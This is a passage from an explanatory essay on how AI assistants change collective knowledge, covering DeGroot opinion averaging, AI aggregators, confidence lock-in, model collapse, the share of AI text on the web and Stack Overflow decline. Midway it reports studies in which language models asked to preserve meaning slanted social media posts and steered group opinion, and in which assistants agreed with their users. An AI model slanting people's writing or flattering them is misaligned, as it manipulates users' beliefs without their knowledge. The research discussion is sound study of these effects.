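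AlphaFold, which Kallel and El Louadi cite as an AI that adds to general knowledge, falls between these cases. It predicts protein shapes that nobody has measured, but it learned to do so from shapes that experimenters had measured.

People don't necessarily have to make the observations themselves. Collins and colleagues also simulated an AI that could learn about the world directly instead of from the population. When this learning took few resources and usually succeeded, the population's knowledge rose substantially, whether or not people checked the AI's answers. When it took few resources but often failed, the population's knowledge fell unless people relearned after wrong answers. An AI with access to hospital records could learn about side effects directly in this sense, if someone had asked the patients what they were taking and recorded their answers.

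## Influence in a network that an AI both learns from and advises

After doctors make their observations, much of the work of combining them happens in repeated conversation. The standard model of this process is DeGroot learning, which the statistician Morris DeGroot set out in 1974. Each person starts with a numerical belief. In every round, she replaces it with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people she listens to.

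Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol estimate how many of every 100,000 patients on a drug will develop an eye disease. Their private signals are 10, 20 and 60, so the efficient answer is the plain average, 30. Ann splits her attention equally between Bob and Carol, Bob listens only to Ann, and Carol listens only to Bob. After one round their estimates are 40, 10 and 20. After two rounds they are 15, 40 and 10, and eventually all three agree on 24.

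The consensus is a weighted average of the first estimates, and each person's weight in it is her influence. Here Ann and Bob each have an influence of 0.4 and Carol has 0.2. A person's influence is the sum of her listeners' influences, each multiplied by the share of attention that listener gives her. Carol gets half of Ann's attention and nobody else's, so her influence is half of Ann's 0.4, or 0.2.

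Unlike people in a cascade, DeGroot learners state their beliefs in full, so all three signals enter the consensus. But Carol's signal gets half the weight of each of the others even though it was just as good, so the process fails at fair counting, one of the four things that pooling needs.

### When nobody's influence stays large

In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) asked when a large society would reach the truth if its members simply kept averaging their neighbors' beliefs. They assumed that private signals are independent and right on average. Beliefs then converge to the truth as the society grows if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks toward zero. People need not have equal influence, because individual errors cancel out as long as no one keeps a fixed share of the influence over the consensus.

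If all listening is mutual and people divide their attention equally among their contacts, a person's influence is her number of contacts divided by the total for everyone. In that case, only people with too large a share of the contacts can keep the society from aggregating its knowledge. In general, influence also depends on how much attention a person pays to others. Suppose everyone in a large society gives 10 percent of their attention to one columnist and spreads the rest evenly. If the columnist spreads her attention in the same way, her influence is about 10 percent. If she gives 90 percent of her attention to her own past view, her influence is about 50 percent, and if she never listens to anyone else, it is 100 percent.

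Golub and Jackson prove that a small group has this effect whenever it keeps a fixed share of everyone's attention, directly or indirectly, as the society grows. They also show that quick agreement doesn't indicate accuracy. A society agrees at once whether everyone copies one person or gives everyone's opinion equal weight.

### Adding an AI to the conversation

An assistant that everybody consults gets a fixed share of everyone's attention, much like the columnist. But it has no private signal of its own. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu and colleagues add an AI aggregator to DeGroot learning. The AI's first output is a weighted average of everyone's private signals, and the training weights, w, determine how much each person's signal counts. After that, two rules apply in every round:

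- new output = r × old output + (1 − r) × weighted average of current beliefs
- new belief = (1 − beta) × average belief of the people she listens to + beta × the AI's output

Persistence, r, is the share of its last output that the AI keeps, so a low r means fast updating. Reliance, beta, is the weight a person gives to the AI. Everyone still converges to one belief. The learning gap is the distance between that belief and the plain average of all private signals, and the AI improves learning if it shrinks the gap.

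Let T be the matrix of who listens to whom, p(0) the list of private signals, I the identity matrix, and B a matrix with each person's reliance on its diagonal. The consensus is

(w + zT) p(0) / (1 + the sum of z's entries), where z = (1 − r) w (I − (I − B)T)⁻¹.

The inverse adds up all the routes a signal can take through any number of rounds of conversation before it reaches the AI. If everyone has the same reliance, the AI's first output gets a share of beta / (beta + 1 − r) in the consensus, and people's beliefs after their first round of conversation supply the rest. With beta at 0.5, the AI's share is one half when r is 0.5 and five sixths when r is 0.9.

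The AI's share of influence stays large however many people there are. The society can still learn the truth if the training weights are spread widely enough, because the AI's first output is an average of people's signals. If that output rested on one person's signal, the society would not learn the truth.

### Two hundred city doctors and a hundred rural ones

Acemoglu and colleagues study a population of two groups in which people mostly listen to their own group. Suppose there are 200 city doctors and 100 rural ones, and two doctors in the same group are five times as likely to be linked as two in different groups. City doctors then give 10/11 of their attention to one another and 1/11 to rural doctors. Rural doctors give 5/7 to one another and 2/7 to city doctors.

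If all signals are equally good, the city doctors should have two thirds of the influence. Without an AI, they have 22/29, or 0.759. The next table shows their influence for different training weights when everyone has a reliance of 0.5. In the last column, the AI hardly changes its first output.

| Training weight on city doctors | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.498 | 0.433 | 0.400 |
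| 67% (their share of the population) | 0.692 | 0.675 | 0.667 |
| 90% | 0.861 | 0.887 | 0.900 |

With proportional weights, the AI removes most of the city doctors' excess influence. When r = 0.5, half of the consensus comes from the AI's first output, where the city doctors have an influence of 0.667. The other half comes from beliefs that people have already discussed, where they have an influence of 0.717. Their influence on the consensus is the average, 0.692.

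When 90 percent of the training weight is on city doctors, the outcome is worse with the AI than without it. Slower updating widens the gap in this case but narrows it when the weights are proportional. Slow updating preserves the AI's first output, so it helps only if the training weights were about right.

The learning gap can exaggerate the damage. If all 300 doctors make independent errors, the consensus without AI is as accurate as the plain average of 289 signals, because even an unequally weighted average cancels most of the errors. Proportional training raises the figure to 299, and majority-heavy training lowers it to 256. With a million doctors in the same proportions, the consensus would be almost exactly right in all three cases, as Golub and Jackson's condition implies.

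The weights matter much more if doctors in the same group share errors, for example because they trained at the same schools, and the plain average is then no longer the best answer. If errors have a correlation of 0.2 within each group and none between groups, the city doctors should have an influence of about 0.505, because the two groups' averages are almost equally reliable. The closest entry in the table is 0.498, in the first row, which gives most of the training weight to the minority. A developer who wants fair counting therefore needs to know how correlated people's errors are as well as how many people are in each group.

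### Training weights that work everywhere

A developer who knows who listens to whom and who uses the AI can always find a range of training weights that improves on having no AI. In the example with r = 0.5, that range gives the city doctors 51 to 76 percent of the weight. Above 76 percent the AI reinforces their dominance, and below 51 percent it overcorrects.

In practice nobody knows these patterns precisely, and they change. The table below keeps the proportional weights and r = 0.5 but varies who uses the AI.

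| Who uses the AI | City doctors' influence |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.759 |
| Everyone, with reliance 0.5 | 0.692 |
| Only city doctors, with reliance 0.5 | 0.652 |
| Only rural doctors, with reliance 0.5 | 0.789 |

If only rural doctors use the AI, it passes city opinion to them but not theirs to the city, so the training weights that helped before now do harm.

Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask for robust improvement, meaning that one set of training weights must narrow the gap for every level of segregation in a given range and every combination of reliance in the two groups. They prove that there is a threshold for r, which is always at least one half. Essentially no training weights achieve robust improvement below the threshold, and a range of them does above it.

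When r = 0.5 in the example, an AI used by rural doctors alone helps only if the weight on city doctors is below 54 percent. If city doctors rely on it almost completely and rural doctors hardly at all, it helps only if that weight is above 61 percent. The conflict arises because no weight satisfies both conditions. As r rises, the first limit goes up and the second goes down, because the AI's output depends less on beliefs that conversation and earlier outputs have already shaped. The two limits meet at an r of about 0.69.

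That figure assumes the developer knows that links are five times as likely within groups as between them. If the ratio could be anything from 5 to 41, which is wide enough to meet the theorem's conditions, the threshold rises to about 0.98. The AI would then replace only 2 percent of its output per round and need 34 rounds to replace half. Whether a real assistant is that slow depends on how long a round lasts. If doctors revise their views every day, half the output would change in about a month, and many models would meet the standard. If they revise them once a quarter, the same change would take more than eight years.

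Robust improvement is a very demanding test because its hardest cases are those where one group relies on the AI almost completely and the other ignores it. A ratio of 41 means that city doctors give about 99 percent of their attention to one another. In the example, a fast AI with proportional weights still does considerably better than no AI. The theorem implies only that a fast AI isn't guaranteed to help if the developer has misjudged the network or the users, not that fast updating makes learning worse.

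### Correcting for a dominant majority

Some results for overweighting a group hold at any updating speed. If both groups rely equally on the AI and the majority is twice the size of the minority, a training weight of more than 80 percent on the majority always worsens learning, and the gap widens as segregation increases. Without AI, such a majority could have at most 80 percent of the influence, however segregated the groups were, so a higher training weight can only add to its dominance.

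Favouring the minority has less predictable effects. The table below compares the two policies at r = 0.5, with a reliance of 0.5 on the majority-heavy AI and 0.1 on the minority-heavy one. The efficient figure is 0.667 throughout.

| How much likelier links are within groups | No AI | 90% of weight on majority | 40% of weight on majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0.667 | 0.783 | 0.622 |
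| 5 times | 0.759 | 0.861 | 0.656 |
| 50 times | 0.795 | 0.895 | 0.511 |

Without segregation, the majority has no excess influence to correct, so an AI weighted toward the minority gives the minority too much influence. With moderate segregation, the same AI brings the majority's influence close to the efficient level. When the groups hardly speak to each other, most information passes between them through the AI, so its weighting toward the minority largely determines the consensus.

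The correction also depends on how much people rely on the AI. In the middle row, raising their reliance from 0.1 to 0.5 would lower the majority's influence from 0.656 to 0.498. The AI would then do more harm than good, even though its training weights had not changed. A developer who reweighted the data successfully for occasional users would have to reweight it again as people came to rely on the AI more.

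### One AI for everything or one for each topic

So far everyone has had a signal about the same question. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider two topics, each of which only one group knows about. For example, city doctors might have seen the side effects of a new drug, and rural doctors the side effects of a pesticide. The efficient consensus on each topic is the average signal of the informed group, so that group should have an influence of 1.

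A local aggregator trains only on the informed group's beliefs about its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Suppose r is 0.5, the informed group's reliance is 0.5 and the other group's is 0.3. The global AI in the next table also has r = 0.5, and everyone's reliance on it is 0.5.

| Arrangement | City doctors' influence on the drug | Rural doctors' influence on the pesticide |
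|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.759 | 0.241 |
| Global AI, proportional weights | 0.692 | 0.308 |
| Global AI, all weight on city doctors | 0.934 | 0.066 |
| Two local AIs | 0.927 | 0.755 |

Under a global AI the two figures always add up to 1, because it uses the same training weights for both topics. If the city doctors gain influence on the drug, they gain the same amount on the pesticide, where they have no evidence. The learning gaps on the two topics therefore also add up to 1. With local aggregators the gaps always add up to less than 1 (0.32 in this example), so the global AI must be worse on at least one topic. It may be better on the other, as the third row shows.

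This result is about using one set of weights for every topic, so it does not show that a society needs many separate models. A single large model that gave more weight to ophthalmologists on eyes and to farmers on crops would count as a pair of local aggregators in this theory. Training on all available text may not produce such weights, but the theorem doesn't rule them out.

The local aggregators also have a large built-in advantage because the model assumes that someone has already identified the informed group. If the pesticide aggregator trained only on city doctors, the rural doctors' influence on that topic would fall to 0.090, far below the 0.241 they have without AI. In this example, the aggregator still does better than no AI as long as city doctors supply less than about 74 percent of its input. A new side effect is a hard case because nobody knows in advance which doctors will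 see it.

The size of the advantage also depends on how the model treats ignorance. People with no signal start with a belief of zero, and others average that zero in as if it were evidence. If uninformed people said "I don't know" and their listeners ignored them, even a network without AI would do much better on both topics. The experiments in which AI advice made such answers rare suggest that we can't assume people would give them.

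### When the truth keeps moving

In the aggregator model, everyone receives one signal at the start and no new evidence arrives, so an AI that updates slowly doesn't become outdated. An AI that never changed would preserve an average of the original signals, which is the best evidence the society will ever have. In reality, evidence keeps arriving, and a slow AI takes a long time to reflect it.

Suppose the true value moves by about 1 unit per round in a random direction, and the average belief that the AI trains on misses it by about 3 units, with independent errors each round. Leaving aside the AI's effect on those beliefs, its typical error would be 2.1 units at r = 0.5, 1.9 at r = 0.7 and 5.0 at r = 0.98. Some persistence helps because it smooths out noise, but the persistence needed for robust improvement in the wider range of networks would make this AI badly out of date. A regulator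 therefore can't use the theorem alone to decide how often developers should retrain their models.

Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2018), in *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment*, study people who receive new signals about a changing truth while learning from their neighbours' past estimates. They find that people who average naively always fall short of the best achievable accuracy, because their neighbours' estimates mix recent evidence with old. Learning well requires separating the two, which people can do only if their neighbours' signals differ in quality.

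### People who know where an opinion came from

Dasaratha and colleagues illustrate the value of such differences with the example of many news outlets that all draw on one source. The same reasoning applies to doctors who all consult one AI. Suppose the true risk is 30 in 100,000, the AI's answer is 40, and each doctor combines that answer with an independent signal. If every doctor gives her own signal a weight of 0.6 and the AI's answer a weight of 0.4, the average of their opinions is about 34, however many doctors there are. A reader of these opinions who knows neither the truth nor the AI's answer can't remove the AI's error, even if she reasons perfectly.

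Now suppose that half of the doctors have weaker signals and give them a weight of only 0.3. Their average opinion is 37, while the others still average 34. Both averages mix the truth with the AI's answer, but in different proportions, so a reader who knows the weights can solve for the truth as (7 × 34 − 4 × 37) / 3 = 30. This requires subtracting the opinions of the doctors who relied more on the AI, which a DeGroot learner can't do because she only adds opinions with positive weights.

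The result depends on people knowing who relied on the AI and how much. Dasaratha and colleagues show that giving everyone better signals can severely damage pooling if it makes the signals all alike. If the weaker doctors' signals improved until they matched the others, the reader would be left with only the first average, 34.

People's behavior falls between mechanical averaging and this kind of inference. Golub and Jackson cite experiments in which people in three-person networks updated fairly well in some situations but had trouble with repeated observations (as in Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker's number game) and with indirect information of uncertain origin. Mechanical averaging is therefore a reasonable first approximation for users who can't trace an opinion back to an AI, including those who mistake their own view, repeated back to them, for new evidence. It is less accurate for professionals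 who know how their colleagues reach their conclusions and who could change how much they rely on the AI if it proved wrong, because the model keeps reliance fixed.

### An AI with views of its own

The aggregator in the model only averages what people believe. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* that language models also add a slant. They asked nine models, including GPT-5.6-luna, to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the meaning. All the models shifted the opinions expressed in the posts, for example toward gun control and against atheism, and models from different companies mostly shifted them in similar ways.

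Tsirtsis and colleagues then model a network where the AI pulls each post slightly toward a fixed position before others read it. People also keep some weight on their original opinion, called stubbornness. Suppose everyone gives as much attention as they receive, the AI moves each post a tenth of the way toward its position, and stubbornness is 0.1. The average opinion then shifts 4.7 times as far as a single edit would move it. With no stubbornness, as in DeGroot learning, the population would end up at exactly the AI's position, like the society whose columnist never listens. In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, where an AI edited the posts of up to 60 percent of users, the shift was as much as 8.9 times the initial bias.

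These simulations used edits by a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, and assumed that users accept every edit. But they show that an AI could weigh everyone's evidence fairly and still move the consensus by then adding the same small error for everyone. Adjusting the training weights would not remove this risk.

The averaging rule may fit AI agents even less well than it fits people. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models (2026)* reports that language models in conversation typically reached a consensus, which depended on the subject and the models' own biases but hardly on their initial positions. If agents like these pooled doctors' reports by discussing them, their conclusion might reflect little of what the doctors had seen.

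The aggregator model also gives everyone the same output, whereas many assistants adapt to the user. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a simulation study, found that personalisation increases a model's influence when the model tends to agree or disagree with its user. Under DeGroot's rule, if all the doctors gave a weight of 0.5 to an assistant that simply repeated each user's own belief, the city doctors' influence would stay at 0.759, but disagreement between the groups would take more than twice as long to halve. If only the city doctors used it, their influence would rise to 0.863, because they would give less weight to rural doctors while rural doctors gave them as much weight as before.

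## Training on text that earlier models helped to write

The aggregator model leaves out the new observations people keep making and how confident they are in their beliefs. Once it includes both, two separate faults can develop when developers train models on text that earlier models influenced.

Training on text that earlier models helped to write can count the same evidence twice, which makes beliefs too confident, and it can also lose rare material. Models reproduce common facts more reliably than rare ones, so a record that passes through several models can become too narrow. Either fault could occur without the other. Repeating every case report ten times would lose no information but would make readers far too confident. If the three Boston patients were dropped from the record, readers could not recover that information by being more cautious.

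### An echo that comes back at full strength

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models double counting between an AI and its users. Each user estimates a quantity, such as the risk of a side effect, and makes one new, noisy measurement every round. The AI combines all the users' current beliefs and sends the result back to them. A belief's confidence is its precision, the reciprocal of its variance. Precision adds up across independent pieces of evidence. If we count it in measurements, a user who relies only on five measurements of her own has a confidence of 5.

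Each user multiplies the AI's stated confidence by a trust weight, where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means taking it at face value. The AI weights each user's stated confidence in the same way. Each side then adds the result to its own confidence, treating the other's belief as independent evidence even though that belief already includes what the other side was told earlier.

Suppose there are 100 users and both trust weights are 0.1. If every user's confidence rises by 1, the AI's rises by 100 × 0.1, or 10. In the next round, each user adds 0.1 × 10, or 1, to her own confidence. The increase has come back at full size, although nobody has measured anything new. In general, the echo returns multiplied by

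number of users × the AI's trust in users × users' trust in the AI.

If this product is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and beliefs approach the truth as measurements accumulate. If it is above 1, the echoes grow stronger, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the shared belief settles on a false value, which they call lock-in. In the example, the product is exactly 1, where beliefs still approach the truth but users eventually become overconfident. Trust weights of 0.11 would raise the product above 1.

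The next table shows one user's confidence after 100 rounds, when the group has made 10,000 measurements. It leaves out the AI's own measurements, which do not affect the threshold.

| Both trust weights | Echo multiplied by | One user's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 481 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 2,550 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 756,000 |

New evidence cannot correct the belief in the last row because it arrives at a constant rate, while the echoed confidence grows by about 10 percent a round. The earliest measurements have also been echoed the most times, so those from the first 20 rounds end up with 85 percent of the weight in the final belief, however long people keep measuring.

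A false value may still be close to the truth. If users' errors are independent, the final belief in the last row is as accurate as the plain average of about 2,100 measurements, which is good enough for most purposes. But later evidence can hardly change that belief. This is harmful if the early evidence shared an error, for example because no study had yet looked for the side effect, or if the truth changes afterwards.

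### Is the trust high enough in practice?

With a million users, trust weights just above 0.001 would cross the threshold for lock-in. But Qiu and colleagues caution that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, so lock-in may not be inevitable. For example, a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private conversation with five friends.

Lock-in also depends on whether the AI adds up its users' confidence or averages it. An AI that averages gives each of 100 users a weight of 0.01, so the echo is multiplied only by the users' trust in the AI. Lock-in would then require users to give the AI's confidence a weight above 1.

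Users may also suspect an echo and discount it. When trust differs between users, lock-in depends on the product of the two weights for each user, summed over all users. With both weights at 0.11, 18 of the 100 users could prevent lock-in by no longer adding the AI's belief to their own, because the sum would fall to 0.99, just below the threshold of 1. Lock-in would also fade if trust fell later. If both weights dropped from 0.11 to 0.09 after the hundredth round, the echoed confidence would shrink by 10 percent a round, from 756,000 to about 20 after another hundred rounds.

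Another reply is that models also learn from sources other than their users. Qiu and colleagues accept that these sources and human fact-checking work against lock-in, but leave open how strongly. In their equations, an extra source does not help by itself, because its evidence also arrives at a steady rate and the echo outgrows it. The source helps if it leads developers to give users' text less weight, or if it shows people that the accepted answer is wrong and they trust the AI less.

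### Simulated users and real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The model played 100 people with opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and an authority that saw the group's opinions and advised each person. After 200 rounds, opinions on each of the four topics had converged near one end of the range.

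The instructions probably contributed to this result. They required the authority to choose one of the existing opinions, so variety could easily disappear, and they required the agents to take an unambiguous stance. The simulation shows that opinions can converge in such a loop, but it does not test whether a false belief would survive contrary evidence, because no new evidence arrived and the topics were largely matters of value.

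To study real users, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. They measured variety by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be in the tree. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

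On this measure, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend also turned downward at each of the three dates with enough data when the site switched to a new GPT version. Slow changes in who uses a chatbot, or why, would not normally produce a sudden bend on those dates.

But a new version could cause such a bend without having learned anything from users. It might attract different tasks, or answer in a different style that prompts different follow-up messages. To rule out a change in who was using the site, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 percent of users across the switches. Variety fell on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and they say they do not know why variety fell. Variety in what people write about is also only a rough guide to variety in what they believe. They propose a better test, in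 which a browser extension would alter the chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users.

### Losing rare material

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs when successive models are trained on the output of earlier ones. Sampling is part of the cause. Suppose a word appears once in a text of 30,000 words, and a model generates a new text of the same length by drawing words at the same frequencies. The new text will omit that word 37 percent of the time, but it will almost never omit a word that appeared ten times. A model trained only on the new text cannot recover a missing word, so the losses accumulate.

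Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2024, when they showed that models trained on their predecessors' output lost rare content first. That year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that developers could avoid collapse by keeping the original data and adding generated text to it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* reproduces both findings with small models and measures how much fresh human text is needed. The first model in the table below was trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and predicts each word from the two before it. The second is OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, which was trained on Wikipedia articles.

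| Training text for each new model | Rare words left, Darwin (12 generations) | Rare words left, OPT-125m (10 generations) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% | 59% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 69% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 81% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 89% |
| All past text kept | 100% | not tested |

Random sampling alone predicts the Darwin figures almost exactly. When OPT-125m trains only on its own output, it keeps more words than sampling would predict, probably because each generation starts from the same pretrained model, which still contains words that the training text has lost.

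Keeping all past text preserved every rare word, although the models still became somewhat worse at predicting human writing. Total collapse is easy to avoid because developers hold large archives of text from before 2022. Researchers disagree about what counts as collapse, and Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2026 that unrealistic assumptions in research on collapse distract from more practical threats.

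### Faithful copies of outdated facts

An archive cannot supply what people have learned since its text was written. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* therefore distinguishes lossy copying, in which a model loses something that is still true, from stale knowledge, in which it repeats something that is no longer true. Stale knowledge is the problem behind Rogers' paradox.

To tell them apart, the paper uses 2,000 invented people, each living in one of 50 cities. Between generations, each person moves to another city with a fixed probability. Each new version of OPT-125m is trained on sentences about where people live. Thirty percent of these sentences are fresh and correct, and the previous version generates the rest. In one design, each version starts again from the original pretrained model. In the other, it continues from the previous version and so inherits what that version had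 learned. The table gives the share of people whose current city the model names correctly, with the share of outdated answers in brackets.

| Chance that a person moves | Starts again | Inherits | Starts again, all text fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% (0%) | 65% (0%) | 55% |
| 10% | 18% (3%) | 50% (8%) | 53% |
| 40% | 12% (8%) | 28% (21%) | 53% |

Models that inherit information from earlier versions have a large advantage when nobody moves, because each version adds to what the last one learned. If people move often, these models still give more correct answers than models that start without that information, but they also give more than twice as many outdated ones. An outdated answer may do more harm than a missing one, since it gives the user no reason to look further.

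Old text probably has a similar effect, though the paper did not test an archive in the changing world. A model that always gives the most common answer in its training text is especially slow to correct itself. In the paper's example of people who either ask the model or find out for themselves, it needs 32 percent fresh text to stay 70 percent accurate, instead of about 12 percent. Such an assistant could keep denying a link between semaglutide and NAION until reports of the link outnumbered the earlier text. Dating documents and retrieving recent ones would reduce this risk.

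Users can also reduce it by checking answers and finding out for themselves when one is wrong. If checking costs 0.05 in the same example, it raises the average payoff from 0.70 to 0.93, and it remains worthwhile as long as it costs less than 0.21.

### Individual savings and shared losses

If heavy use makes later models worse, each person who uses AI to save effort helps make it worse for everyone else. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) studies this with a game in which people work in pairs and share the benefit equally. Each person can do the work, use AI or do nothing. AI takes less effort than human work, but its quality declines as more people use it.

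In one of the paper's illustrations, a person's own work costs her 1 and gives her and her partner a benefit of 1.5 each. Using AI costs her 0.7, and the AI's output is as good as a person's when hardly anyone uses it and half as good when everyone does. Without AI, everyone works and gets a net benefit of 2. The first AI users get 2.3, so others follow until the decline in quality cancels the saving. At that point, 40 percent of people use AI and everyone gets 1.88.

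Baumann and colleagues prove that welfare always falls when people would have done the task without AI and some of them still do it themselves after AI arrives. A person who still does her own work puts in the same effort as before, but her partner now sometimes contributes worse work, so she must be worse off. AI users are also worse off, because they do no better than she does; otherwise more people would switch to AI.

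The best amount of AI use can still be above zero. In the illustration, welfare peaks at 2.015, when 10 percent of people use AI. As long as quality declines in a straight line, this kind of mixed population always uses AI four times as much as would be best.

The result also depends on how fast the quality of AI work declines as more people use AI. With the same costs, welfare would rise if quality fell by less than a tenth when everybody used it. Archives of human text may well keep the loss that small. The model assumes that AI work is never better than human work, which is no longer true of many tasks. For work that nobody would do without AI, such as routine transcripts of meetings, AI raises welfare even if its quality declines steeply.

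The losses can spread when people use AI out of habit. Suppose people spend a fifth of their time on such routine work and must use AI for either everything or nothing. More of them then choose AI, and the overall loss in the illustration grows from 0.12 to 0.28, even though AI helps with the routine work.

### A narrowing of what people know

People's knowledge can become narrower even if no model deteriorates. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, argues that language models tend to produce output near the centre of what they learned, so people who rely on them may seldom meet unusual ideas. This "knowledge collapse" happens in a community, whereas model collapse happens in a series of models. (Acemoglu and colleagues use the same term for a different process, in which general knowledge declines because people make less effort to learn.)

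In Peterson's model, people choose between traditional ways of learning and a cheaper AI-assisted one. When AI-generated content was 20 percent cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. But people, unlike AI models, can choose what to learn from. If they realise that rare knowledge is valuable, they may make the effort to look for it, which limits how much public knowledge narrows. They can't do this for knowledge they don't know exists, as when a doctor has never heard of an eye disease and so can't know to look it up.

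The web shows some evidence of narrowing. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared English-language pages first archived between August 2022 and May 2025. Pages written with AI scored 33 percent higher than other pages on a measure of similarity in meaning, and months with more AI text had less variety overall. But the researchers found no significant rise in false statements and no significant loss of variety in writing style, although most of the American adults they surveyed believed both had happened. The greater similarity may partly reflect the kinds of pages people use AI to write, such as product descriptions, so it doesn't prove that anyone's ideas became narrower.

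### How much of the web AI has written

Estimates range from a tenth of pages to half, largely because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in any language, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
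| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language pages, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English-language articles, early 2026 | 50% |

New web pages contain a higher share of AI text than the web as a whole, which still includes much older writing. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's launch. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center, which published the study, warns that these are not a random sample.

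Graphite, a search-marketing firm, found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025, and suspects that publishers lost interest because such articles do badly in search results. Its count covers only articles and lists of at least 100 words, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). By contrast, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found that the AI share of all pages has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the two years before. Both findings can be right, because even if the AI share of new pages has stopped growing, the share of all pages keeps rising towards it.

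The gap between 10 and 33 percent for English-language pages is harder to explain. Both studies used the public archive Common Crawl and the detector Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues counted pages with significant signs of AI authorship, while Visokay and colleagues counted all pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text and corrected for the detector's errors. Visokay and colleagues also used a second detector, but it did barely better than chance on web pages, so their estimate depends mainly on Open Pangram and the correction. Their published range for the whole web, 22.9 to 24.4 percent, therefore understates the uncertainty.

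None of these figures measures how much of the evidence on the web only repeats what an assistant said. A detector may flag a case report that a doctor asked an assistant to tidy, even though the report adds what she saw. No detector would flag the text of another doctor who reads "no known link" in an assistant's answer and repeats it in her own words, though she adds no new evidence.

### What developers' filters keep

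Developers filter web text before training on it, so how much AI-written text a model learns from depends largely on what they remove. *AICC* (2025), which describes a large public collection of web text, follows an established series of steps: removing exact and near duplicates, sorting pages by language, applying rules about text quality, and blocking unsafe sites and words. None of these steps tests for AI authorship. Removing duplicates prevents some double counting, but two pages that express the same AI answer in different words will usually both remain.

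Some quality filters may even favour AI text. *Gaperon* (2025) examines a widely used filter from DCLM, a public project on training data. Its makers trained it to prefer text that resembles either popular Reddit explanations or a set of AI-generated instructions. Nobody seems to have measured how much this raises the share of AI text, though it is an obvious test.

Filters that select typical text can also speed up the loss of rare material. In the experiments on repeated training, OPT-125m kept 57 percent of its rare words when a filter discarded a random half of its output, but only 5 percent when the filter kept the half to which the model assigned the highest probability. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* contrasts this with a 2025 study by Drayson and colleagues, who prevented collapse by using an AI detector to select training text. A detector penalises phrases that models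 overuse, so its effect is roughly the opposite of a filter that keeps the most probable text.

Large models may need less filtering of their training data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filtering seems to matter less as computing power grows. But its data came from before 2023 and probably contained little AI-written text, so the finding may not hold for text from the web in 2026.

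A developer could avoid much AI text by favouring well-connected websites, but filtering out the least connected ones would also remove local knowledge of the kind Hayek described. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 11.6 percent of pages in the most central group of sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 percent in the least central. The least central sites belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, including a dog-walking service in Louisville and a roofing contractor in France. The owners of these sites are the people most likely to have that local knowledge.

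## Whether private knowledge reaches the public record

AI developers can filter only published text, and people may know and use things they never publish. For example, a programmer who finds that a new version of a library breaks an old function has a private signal. She uses it when she rewrites her code, and she publishes it when she describes the fault where others can read about it. Before AI assistants, she often had to post a public question to get help. Now she can describe the fault to an assistant and fix her code without anyone else learning what she found.

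### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

The effect is easiest to measure on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly post and answer questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared its posts with those on four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming sites, one Russian and one Chinese, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in both countries. The other two were mathematics forums, because early versions of ChatGPT were bad at mathematics.

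In the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15 percent relative to those sites. By the end of that period, they had fallen by about 25 percent. Questions alone fell by 10 percent on average, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. The true effects were probably larger, because some users of the comparison sites will also have switched to ChatGPT.

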